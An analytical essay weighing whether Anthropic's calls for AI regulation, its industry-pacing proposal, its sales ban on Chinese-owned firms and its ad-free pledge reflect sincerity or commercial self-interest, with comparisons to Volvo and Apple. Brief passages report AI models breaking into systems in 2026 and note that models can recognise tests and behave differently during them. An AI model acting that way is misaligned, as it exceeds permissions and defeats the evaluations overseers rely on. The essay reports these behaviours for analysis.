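Voluntary restraint can prevent a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models polluting companies and members of the public who can campaign for a law against pollution. People campaign only if they expect the law to be worth more to them than the campaign costs in money and effort. Suppose a law would be worth $80 million to the public, a campaign would cost $50 million, and compliance would cost the industry $100 million. People will campaign. But if the industry first makes voluntary cuts worth $40 million to the public, a law could add only another $40 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. If those cuts cost the industry $30 million, it saves $70 million by avoiding the law. The economists also found that American companies reduced their toxic emissions when membership of conservation groups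 grew, which they took as a sign that regulation had become more likely.

A company with this strategy wants its promises to replace a law, whereas Anthropic has asked for laws in addition to its promises. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on TheZvi, Dario Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic's voluntary measures could still benefit it, because legislators often copy existing practice, and a company whose practice becomes law has to change little to comply.

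A company can also profit from rules that make business more expensive for everyone. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argue that raising a competitor's costs can pay immediately, even if the competitor survives, because the competitor will then charge more or sell less. Selling below cost to bankrupt a competitor, by contrast, loses money at once and may never pay off. One way to raise competitors' costs is to lobby for regulation. The leading company can profit even if the regulation raises its own costs, as long as the price it can charge rises by more. If a rule adds $5 to the cost of each unit for rivals and $1 for the leader, and the market price rises by $3, the leader earns $2 more on every unit it sells.

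The economist Bruce Yandle (1983) explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* why such rules often have sincere supporters as well. Baptists support laws that ban Sunday liquor sales because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like the same laws because they profit when legal shops are closed. The Baptists give politicians a moral argument to repeat in public. An AI company may contain both kinds of supporter, with researchers who want a law because they fear the technology and investors who want it because they expect it to hurt competitors.

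### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a law requires AI companies to write safety reports and pay for audits, and complying costs each company $10 million a year, whatever its size. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies earning less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
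| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If every company must comply, the law could put the smallest out of business while barely affecting the largest. The exemption removes the largest company's advantage over the smallest, since only the largest pays the $10 million. It keeps an advantage only over companies just above the threshold. A fixed cost also doesn't raise the cost of each additional sale, so rivals that stay in business have little reason to raise their prices. The largest company therefore gains mainly if the cost keeps competitors out of the market.

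Anthropic proposed its own thresholds in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposed rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would fall below the revenue threshold, but a well-funded one with no sales would still be covered because of its research spending, and that is the kind of start-up most likely to threaten Anthropic.

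Even so, $10 million in paperwork would probably not stop a newcomer that spends $1.2 billion a year, since it is about 0.8 per cent of the budget. The same sum is about 0.03 per cent of the $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the twelve months to September 2026. A rule that delayed the newcomer's first model by six months could hurt it far more than the audits.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

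Members of the Trump administration distrusted companies that asked for regulation well before they singled out Anthropic. In February 2025, Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that those who demand regulation most aggressively are "very often the people who already have an incumbent advantage in the market", according to From the New World's *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*.

That October, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for state laws that were damaging start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry comes to control the agency meant to oversee it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil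 Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Sacks used the term more loosely, for a company that promotes rules because they will hurt its competitors.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, preferred a national standard, and had backed a California law only because Congress was slow. He also argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

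The thresholds are a good answer to the claim about start-ups but not to the claim about fear-mongering, since a company can exaggerate a danger while supporting a well-designed law. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that Sacks had made that charge in May 2025, when he said that fears of uncontrollable AI and mass unemployment were legitimate but that Anthropic inflated them without evidence. The break-ins by several companies' models in 2026 have made warnings about losing control harder to dismiss, but they have no bearing on whether Anthropic exaggerated the threat to jobs.

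Sacks also has financial interests. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reports that Craft Ventures, the investment fund he co-founded, put $22 million into an AI start-up that makes tools for government contractors. Sacks said that he and the fund had sold most of their stakes in AI and cryptocurrency projects. Neither his financial interest in light regulation nor Anthropic's possible gains make their claims false.

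By August 2026 Sacks was calling the approval system that Amodei favoured a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices known for their queues. He predicted that it would slow the industry horribly and that it would be pure regulatory capture. These predictions are hard to reconcile if only the leading companies have to wait for approval, because they earn the most from new models and would lose the most from delays. The system would protect them only if it also held back the companies trying to catch up.

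### What the companies did about state laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for a weaker bill that would not have let the state punish a company before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it. tportal reports that Anthropic opposed the bill, but that description is closer to the company's first position than to its final one.

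SB 53, a milder bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, now law) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought a weaker bill, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Said after it passed that it could "live with it" |
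| Google | Opposed | Did not publicly support it |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a step in the right direction |

The record on SB 1047 does not fit a simple theory of raising rivals' costs. A fixed compliance cost would have been a much smaller burden for Google and Meta, which each had more than $160 billion in revenue in 2024, than for Anthropic, which had less than $1 billion. If these companies had supported whatever hurt smaller rivals, Google and Meta would have backed the bill and Anthropic would have fought it. Amodei had also been asking for regulation since at least 2023, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Anthropic was then a small company that had just begun selling Claude.

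But SB 1047's costs were not all fixed. Meta let anyone download and alter its models, so it feared being held liable for other people's changes. Anthropic kept its models on its own servers and did not face that risk. A company in Anthropic's position that cared only about profit could have welcomed a law that made Meta's approach legally riskier. Anthropic's support for the bill is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but its likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1.

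Complying with SB 53 was easy for Anthropic because it had had a published safety policy since 2023. OpenAI and Google also had such policies. The law still makes it harder for a company to abandon its procedures quietly, although the company may rewrite them if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy. He takes this as proof that the company is willing to write one document for the law while using another "for real".

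The main harm to Anthropic from endorsing SB 53 was probably political. It was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly before it passed, seven months after Vance's warning, and Sacks attacked the company within weeks. OpenAI and Meta avoided that risk by waiting. Anthropic later backed Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act too. Those endorsements add little evidence, because The Decoder describes both as transparency bills and Anthropic probably expected the same benefits, if any, as from supporting SB 53.

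Two other California bills are mostly about the people who check AI systems. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules of conduct for them. A commercial developer has little reason to oppose either bill, because AB 1405 puts its duties on auditors and the defence in SB 813 could save a large developer far more than certification costs. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, endorsed four pending California bills in September 2026, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in Malone News, a newsletter hostile to such laws. A company's support for the early version of SB 813 would be weak evidence of sincerity.

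Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would restrict the company much more than SB 53 does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and an agency that could block dangerous models. The government restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month, so Anthropic's own models were among the most likely to be blocked. A commercial company might still prefer an agency with clear procedures to sudden orders from the Commerce Department.

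### The pacing essay

In September 2026 Amodei went further and proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. For the second, Amodei wanted other companies to join and the government to help. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

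That condition makes the proposal attractive to a commercial company too, because a shared slowdown can be profitable. Suppose the invented company Northgate and its only serious rival each train a $10 billion model every six months, mainly to keep up with the other. If they agree to train one every nine months instead, each saves about $6.7 billion a year and neither falls behind, though their customers wait longer for better models.

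Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements, and Lawfare had warned in June that it might forbid a coordinated pause. Amodei acknowledged the problem and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them. Townhall took this as evidence of a planned cartel, but a sincere company that feared being overtaken would need the same help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

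The leaders of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all expressed support for the plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support is weak evidence that the plan was sincere, because they would share any profit from a cartel. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had already filed confidentially for its stock market listing.

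In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking anyone's permission. He argued that they led the industry so clearly that they did not need a law to restrain the companies trailing them. They also had selfish reasons for caution, he wrote, since a cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers disliked unpredictable models. He said that refusing to slow down unless they got their preferred regulations would prove the plan was a bid for regulatory capture.

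His conclusion is too strong, because a sincere company might reasonably fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to a less careful rival. But acting alone is better evidence of sincerity than asking everyone to act together. Anthropic did some of this in November, when it delayed its next model and put new frontier releases on hold until it could detect misuse better. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic could not assume that its rivals would wait. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so waiting probably hurt it less in the short term.

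### Which terms would favour the leaders

A slowdown could protect the leading companies or help others catch up, depending on how the rules define it.

| Possible rule | Companies that would benefit most |
|---|---|
| Every developer may improve its models by the same amount each year | Those ahead when the rule begins |
| Every developer must wait before using a much better model to build the next | Those ahead, unless they had expected automation to widen their lead |
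| Only developers that beat the best existing model must wait | Those behind |
| Each developer's limit depends on the quality of its safeguards | Those with the best safety work |
| Nobody may release a powerful model for others to download | Those that keep their models on their own servers |

Amodei specified in November that he wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve its successors, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Suppose the leader is 90 days ahead and each new generation takes 180 days to build. If everyone waits 90 days, each generation takes 270 days and the leader stays 90 days ahead, but if only the leader waits, its nearest rival catches up after one generation.

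The effect also depends on how much AI speeds up the work. On TheZvi, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. A waiting period for every company would slow that plan but also protect Anthropic from a rival that succeeded first. Anthropic is now testing a 14-day waiting period on itself, which covers only models that advance the frontier. Because no other company has to follow it for now, the wait is a real sacrifice, but a small one, since Anthropic can still use the new model for safety work and sell it to customers.

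Amodei prefers limits based on models' capabilities to limits on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This suits Anthropic, which has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It also makes sense for safety, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would go further and limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by outside assessors. Anthropic might do well under such a rule if its safeguards really are better, but the project warns that the rule would be hard to enforce competently.

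Two of Amodei's other terms are less convenient for a leading company. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying AI regulations should not protect companies from lawsuits. Townhall had argued in September that he avoided the subject of liability because it would cost Anthropic more than audits would. A large company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would usually ask for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits. Amodei's position is therefore evidence against the cynical reading, but he took it only after critics had raised the issue, and before there was a bill to support. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic opposed a bill that protected it from lawsuits.

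Argil co-founder Brivael Le Pogam raises a different objection, arguing that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator trustworthy and that the companies able to afford large legal teams will end up writing the rules. Exempting start-ups does not solve this problem, because even an agency that regulates only five companies can come to depend on them for information and staff.

### Cutting off Chinese-owned customers

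In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies more than 50 per cent owned by businesses based in China or other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operated. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. Anthropic's annual sales rate was then about $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6 per cent of sales.

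The lost profit would have been smaller than the lost sales. If computing costs were 40 per cent of the price, $300 million in sales would have earned $180 million before other costs. Anthropic could have reduced the loss further by selling the same computing capacity to other customers, if any were waiting.

The ban also had commercial benefits. Anthropic said Chinese-owned companies could use Claude's answers to train competing models, and in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusation suggests that the danger was real and that a ban on sales could not remove it.

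Anthropic also wanted the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which would raise its Chinese rivals' costs directly. Amodei was already arguing for these controls in early 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He would have found it harder to persuade legislators while his company was selling AI services to Chinese-owned businesses. Banning those sales removed the inconsistency, and supporters of export controls could now point to a company that had given up sales for the policy it recommended.

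Anthropic's ban gave it little protection from the White House. Sacks made his accusation less than six weeks later, and within six months the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The administration had also allowed Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China in 2025, so the officials most likely to reward Anthropic did not control the policy. The ban may well have been a net sacrifice, but the estimates of its cost come from Anthropic, which has not published what it thought protection from copying was worth.

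### Political backlash

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its views could make it a target. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the risks the company described, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Axios reported that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

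Companies have a legal incentive to mention every risk in a prospectus, so a warning on its own is weak evidence. But Anthropic could already point to its designation by the Defense Department as a supply-chain risk and to the June export restrictions, which had shut down Fable and Mythos. Government contracts bring in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. On $35 billion of revenue that is less than $350 million, so Anthropic has much more to lose from orders that disrupt its commercial sales than from cancelled government contracts.

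Not all of this hostility came from Anthropic's support for safety. Emarat Al Youm's *"أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها قُبيل أضخم اكتتاب عام* (2026), which relays the Axios report, also mentions personal tensions and officials' complaints that Anthropic lacked transparency and reported AI incidents late. If those complaints are fair, some of the backlash resulted from too little openness about safety.

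Opponents of regulation have also spent heavily on elections. By late 2025 technology companies had put more than $100 million into political groups that favour the industry, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by tportal. One of these groups, Leading the Future, chose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. The gift is part of the cost of Anthropic's support for regulation, but a company hoping to burden its rivals would also have had reason to make it.

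In 2025, a company that wanted only to please Washington would probably have waited until SB 53 passed before praising it, as OpenAI and Meta did. Anthropic's early support may still benefit the company. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* describes Amodei's November proposals as coming while Anthropic prepares for the change. A company thinking far enough ahead could have accepted two years of hostility to gain influence with the next majority.

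## What Volvo and Apple show about safety as a brand

A principle can help sell a product, much as a better engine or a longer guarantee can. The company gives up something its rivals keep, such as income from advertising. Buyers come to associate the company with that choice, and some then pay more or stay longer. The advantage lasts only while rivals don't make the same choice.

Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, built a reputation for safety, and Apple has built one for privacy. Both companies have had these reputations long enough for us to see what they did when their principles became expensive.

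### Volvo's seat belt

In August 1958 Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on a seat belt that its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed. One strap crossed the chest and another the hips, and the wearer could fasten both with one hand. Volvo fitted the belt as standard in the front seats of two models in the Nordic countries in 1959, and in all its cars by 1963. Volvo Cars wrote in 2009 that it had "immediately" let all other carmakers use the patent. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* describes the patent as "given for free to the world".

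The belt's design and patent application are well documented, but the free licence is harder to confirm. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to date the decision to offer it to about 1963. Neither the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* nor the German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* mentions a free licence. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction calls the story well documented, but it relies at least partly on Volvo's own press release. Volvo probably did open the patent, and a licence or letter from the period would show when and on what terms.

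Volvo also shares the credit for the invention. A three-point belt called the Griswold already existed, and the Swedish patent office was unsure whether Bohlin's was new. Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, says its engineers had done research to protect staff on the road, and that Volvo's belt built on it. Vattenfall ended its project in 1959 and left further work to industry, according to *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000), which Vattenfall published.

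Volvo gave up licence fees and the chance to be the only carmaker with the belt when it opened the patent. If other carmakers had paid $1 a belt on 10 million cars a year, with two front belts each, Volvo would have earned $20 million a year. Sales on that scale became realistic after the United States began requiring shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars in 1968, and Volvo's American patent ran until 1979. But Volvo could not have counted on this in 1959. A few years earlier, carmakers had told Vattenfall that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Rivals could also have chosen another belt, or used the Griswold to challenge the patent. Volvo therefore probably expected a much smaller gross cost than hindsight suggests.

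Fitting the belt as standard may have been the riskier decision, because customers were sceptical of it at first. Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, also had a personal reason to want a better belt. According to Volvo Cars, a relative of his had died in a crash partly because of flaws in the older type of belt.

The million lives that Volvo Group mentions are an estimate of how many the belt has saved. Opening the patent must have saved fewer, because without a free licence other carmakers would eventually have paid for the design or fitted a different one.

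### What the reputation brought in

Consumer Reports (2012), an American product-testing organisation, asked people in a telephone survey to name car brands that stood out for safety. Adjusted for how well people knew each brand, Volvo's score was 49 per cent, while Toyota, in third place, had 13 per cent. Volvo had stayed among the ten best-regarded brands for years on its safety reputation alone. But its safety score had fallen from 70 per cent a year earlier, and Consumer Reports warned that Volvo could lose its place in the top ten if the score fell further.

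Volvo's reputation for safety did not make it very profitable. In 2014 Volvo Cars sold a record 465,866 cars and made an operating profit of 2.25 billion kronor on revenue of 130 billion, or 1.7 per cent. But it might have made a loss if buyers had thought its cars no safer than others. If the reputation let Volvo charge 5,000 kronor more per car, less than 2 per cent of its revenue per car, that premium accounted for the whole profit.

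Ten years later, Volvo's shares were at a record low, largely because of weak demand for electric cars. Jim Rowan, its chief executive at the time, told investors that safety was "our superpower" (Hogg, 2024, *Struggling Volvo Cars says ‘safety is our superpower’ as EV ambitions dashed*). Hogg also wrote that automation might make safety standard in every brand.

### How rivals caught up

Crash tests let buyers check a carmaker's safety claims, which helps any rival that can pass. The best-known American awards come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that insurers founded. It often changes its criteria, so a car can win an award one year and miss it the next with the same test results. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, used these changes to separate the award's effect on demand from the effect of the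 car's quality. In Texas between 2014 and 2019, a top award raised demand for a model by about 11 per cent, partly because carmakers and dealers advertised the award.

Buyers seem to weigh safety ratings alongside other factors. In NHTSA and Kelley Blue Book's *New Government 5-Star Safety Ratings* (2009), a survey that included 774 likely car buyers, 56 per cent of consumers said ratings significantly influenced their final choice, but the survey concluded that ratings were not the key factor for most buyers.

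Volvo did well in the tests for years, and in 2021 it became the first carmaker to earn the institute's highest award for every model it sold, according to Jalopnik's *Volvo Is The First Carmaker To Receive The Highest IIHS Rating*. By March 2026, however, IIHS (2026) listed 45 winners of its top award, including eight Mazdas and one Volvo. This doesn't show that Volvo's cars had become unsafe, since two versions of its XC90 won the lesser award and the company sells fewer models than many rivals. But more than a dozen of the top winners started at under $30,000, so buyers no longer had to pay Volvo's prices for a top rating. Consumer Reports also withholds its best safety verdict from most new Volvos because their controls distract drivers.

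Volvo's result on a new test is better evidence of its motives than these awards. In 2012, the institute introduced a test that crashes only a car's front corner into a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury models it tested did acceptably, and Volvo's S60 was one of two that earned the best rating. Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s, long before any American rating rewarded a good result. A company that cared only about profit would have had less reason to do that, although it might have expected such a test eventually.

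Volvo has also dropped safety equipment. It had said that lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, would help reduce severe crashes by 20 per cent. It then removed the sensor from its 2026 models and blamed the supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract, according to Smy's *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes*. Volvo had already made lidar optional, partly to offer the cars to more customers, according to the company statement in Jalopnik's *Volvo Ends Relationship With Luminar, Drops Lidar For 2026 Models*. Volvo said the cars were just as safe without lidar. This may be true, because the software meant to use the sensor never arrived, according to Electrek's *Volvo drops lidar for good on EX90 and ES90, pays owner compensation* (2026). Owners in Norway received about $1,900 each in compensation. But Volvo gave up a protection it had promised,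 and it's unclear how much a replacement supplier would have cost.

### Apple's refusal to unlock a phone

In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the work iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, so the FBI wanted Apple to write software to switch off this protection. Apple had already handed over backups from its own servers but refused to write the software. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that the same tool could open other iPhones. The Justice Department told the court that Apple was apparently worried about its "business model and public brand marketing strategy". The FBI dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone.

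The refusal was unpopular in the United States, where 51 per cent of people in a Pew Research Center survey that month said Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent said it should not. But Apple made more than half its sales abroad, where a phone that the FBI could open might have been harder to sell. If Apple had complied, other governments might also have made the same demand. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have refused too, but it would have been taking a considerable risk for an uncertain return. That makes the refusal at least moderate evidence that Apple was sincere.

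### The tracking rule

Since April 2021 Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, which used this data to target and measure advertisements, said in February 2022 that the rule would cost it about $10 billion that year, or 8 per cent of its 2021 revenue. Meta was campaigning against the rule and had weak results to explain to investors, so it had reason to choose a high figure. Its revenue fell by only about 1 per cent in 2022 and grew by 16 per cent in 2023.

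Advertisers lost money too. The economist Guy Aridor and his colleagues found that click rates fell by about 37 per cent on Meta advertisements that relied on data from outside Meta. Online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost revenue, especially the smaller ones.

Apple sells advertisements in its own App Store. In October 2021, the *Financial Times* published figures from the analytics company Branch showing that Apple's share of iPhone app downloads from advertising had risen from 17 to 58 per cent in a year. Some of this increase may not be real, because the rule made it harder to trace downloads to other companies' advertisements. Apple also takes a commission on many purchases inside apps, so it can gain when an app that loses advertising income starts charging its users.

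Apple earned little from tracking, and the rule raised its rivals' costs. A company interested only in profit would probably have introduced the same rule in Apple's position, so the rule is very weak evidence of sincerity, even though it gave users a choice that many wanted.

Competition authorities objected mainly to how Apple applied the rule. In March 2025 the French authority fined the company €150 million. It accepted the privacy aim but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Users had to consent twice to tracking by an outside app but could refuse it once, and Apple had not at first asked for consent in its own apps. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million that December, also for making other developers ask for consent twice. Germany's authority had reached a preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple might be favouring itself. Apple disputed these findings. A company that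 cared only about privacy would have had no reason to make the rule stricter for others than for itself, although Apple argued that its own use of data was not tracking.

### Where Apple's principle became expensive

Google, whose business depends on advertising, paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Apple's web browser, according to documents in an American competition case. That was about a sixth of Apple's operating profit. Apple had discussed making DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, the default for private browsing, but decided against it. An Apple executive testified that he doubted DuckDuckGo's privacy claims. Cook has defended the Google deal by saying its search engine is the best. Both explanations are reasonable, but Apple would have had to care a great deal about privacy to turn down that much money.

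In 2017, Apple removed apps that help people get round internet censorship from its app store in China. The next year it moved its mainland customers' online data, and the keys that decrypt much of it, to data centres run by a state-owned company. Apple said it had to obey Chinese law. It could not expect to win a public court case there, as it might in the United States, and its main alternative was to withdraw some services or leave. Greater China provided about a fifth of its sales. Leaving might also have pushed Chinese users towards phones with weaker privacy.

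These concessions don't prove that Apple's concern for privacy is false. Apple could have made the same decision in China whether it placed no value on the principle (a *v* of zero in the simple model) or valued it at several billion dollars. The tracking rule is equally uninformative, because even a company with a *v* of zero would profit from it. Observers learn most from decisions where keeping to the principle costs a company something but doesn't threaten a large part of its business. The dispute with the FBI comes closest to this.

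### Buyers and strangers

Volvo's seat belts protect the people who buy its cars, and Apple's privacy settings protect the people who buy its phones. But an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the company responsible.

Car buyers' own safety can conflict with other people's, because in a collision a heavier car protects its occupants but puts the people in the other car at greater risk. Duong and Scott cite earlier research which found that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other car by up to 47 per cent. Buyers still prefer large vehicles, partly because they feel safer in them. Crash ratings don't reflect the protection that extra weight gives, because driving a car into a fixed barrier imitates a collision between two cars of equal weight. Duong and Scott estimate that if ratings included weight, buyers would respond to every 100-pound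 rise in the average car's weight by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier. More accurate ratings could therefore make the roads more dangerous for everyone else.

AI customers have similar incentives. Suppose a fictional company, Northgate, can spend $50 million on either of two precautions. The first would save its customers $100 million by preventing errors in their work. The second would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm to the public, including $10 million in harm to customers. Customers who consider only their own losses would pay up to $100 million for the first precaution and $10 million for the second, although the second does ten times as much good. Some customers would pay more because they care about strangers, but a company could not rely on that to cover the cost.

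A well-designed rating can also make it profitable to protect strangers. To win the institute's top award in 2026, a car must be good at avoiding pedestrians, so a parent who buys a winning car to protect their family also pays to protect people outside it. An AI certificate could work the same way if businesses wanted it as proof of reliability. The certifier would have to require safeguards against catastrophic misuse, because buyers would have little reason to ask for them.

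### A crash test for AI

AILuminate, which the industry group MLCommons launched in December 2024, is probably one of the closest equivalents to a crash test for chatbots. It sends a model thousands of dangerous or sensitive requests and grades the answers on a five-step scale. MLCommons keeps some of the requests secret so developers can't train their models on them. The test can estimate how often a model responds badly to a known type of request, which is useful to businesses that want to avoid embarrassing or illegal answers.

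The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to measure. Crash testers can compare their ratings with deaths on real roads, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a rating against. A test can still measure abilities and behaviour that might lead to one, such as whether a model attacks systems it has no permission to touch. OpenAI's test of Astra, which imitated the Hugging Face attack, did this. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and good behaviour in that one test may not carry over to a new situation.

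A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen created a similar problem when it programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. AI models can learn to recognise tests during training without an engineer programming them to, and researchers have already seen this in some models.

Developers could also adjust a model to pass a test they know about without making it safer in other ways. Surprise tests would make this harder and could provide evidence of motive, as the new crash test did for Volvo. If a company's models do well against a danger that no earlier test covered, the company probably worked on it before there was any reward for doing so.

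### Advertising in Claude

On 4 February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude. The announcement, quoted in Vice's *Anthropic says Claude stays ad free*, said that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and its cheaper Go subscription. Anthropic gave users' trust as its main reason, so the promise is not strictly a safety sacrifice, but it too gives up income that a rival has chosen to pursue.

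The promise benefits users directly. Someone who asks Claude to compare mortgages does not have to wonder whether a bank paid for the answer. But Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* goes too far in claiming that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" to such questions, because a company that sells subscriptions also profits when people come to depend on its product or move to a more expensive plan.

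OpenAI's advertisements started at about $60 for every thousand views, or 6 cents each, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. Suppose 20 million people used the free version of Claude and each saw 50 advertisements a month. Anthropic would collect $720 million a year, about 2 per cent of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. At the same rate, a chatbot with 800 million free users would bring in $28.8 billion a year, although so many advertisements would probably lower the price. The promise to keep Claude ad-free therefore cost Anthropic much less than it would cost a company with a huge free audience. Anthropic relies instead on subscriptions and business customers (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Will Stay Ad-Free*).

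Users may bear some of the cost of keeping Claude ad-free, because without advertising revenue Anthropic has to limit the free version or fund it from other sales. The company said it might consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026).

Anthropic evidently expected the promise to attract customers, because it launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign around the Super Bowl criticising OpenAI's decision. A commercial company with few free users and a rival to embarrass could easily have done the same, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1. The campaign does make the promise more reliable, since Anthropic would look ridiculous if it later put advertisements in Claude. The promise would be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic kept it after gaining hundreds of millions of free users, or when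 a fall in business sales left it short of money.

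## Corporate structures that protect a mission

A *mission lock* is a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose, usually by limiting what they can earn or by giving someone else power over the board. It should be harder to undo than a decision such as keeping advertisements out of Claude, which Anthropic's managers could reverse at any time if they were willing to accept the embarrassment.

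Giving up the right to maximise profit can earn an organisation money. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A non-profit may make a surplus but can't legally pay it to the people who control it. Someone who gives money to feed people overseas can't see whether the food arrives, and a nursing-home resident's family sees little of the care. Such customers have more reason to trust a non-profit, because its managers can't pocket what they save by cheating.

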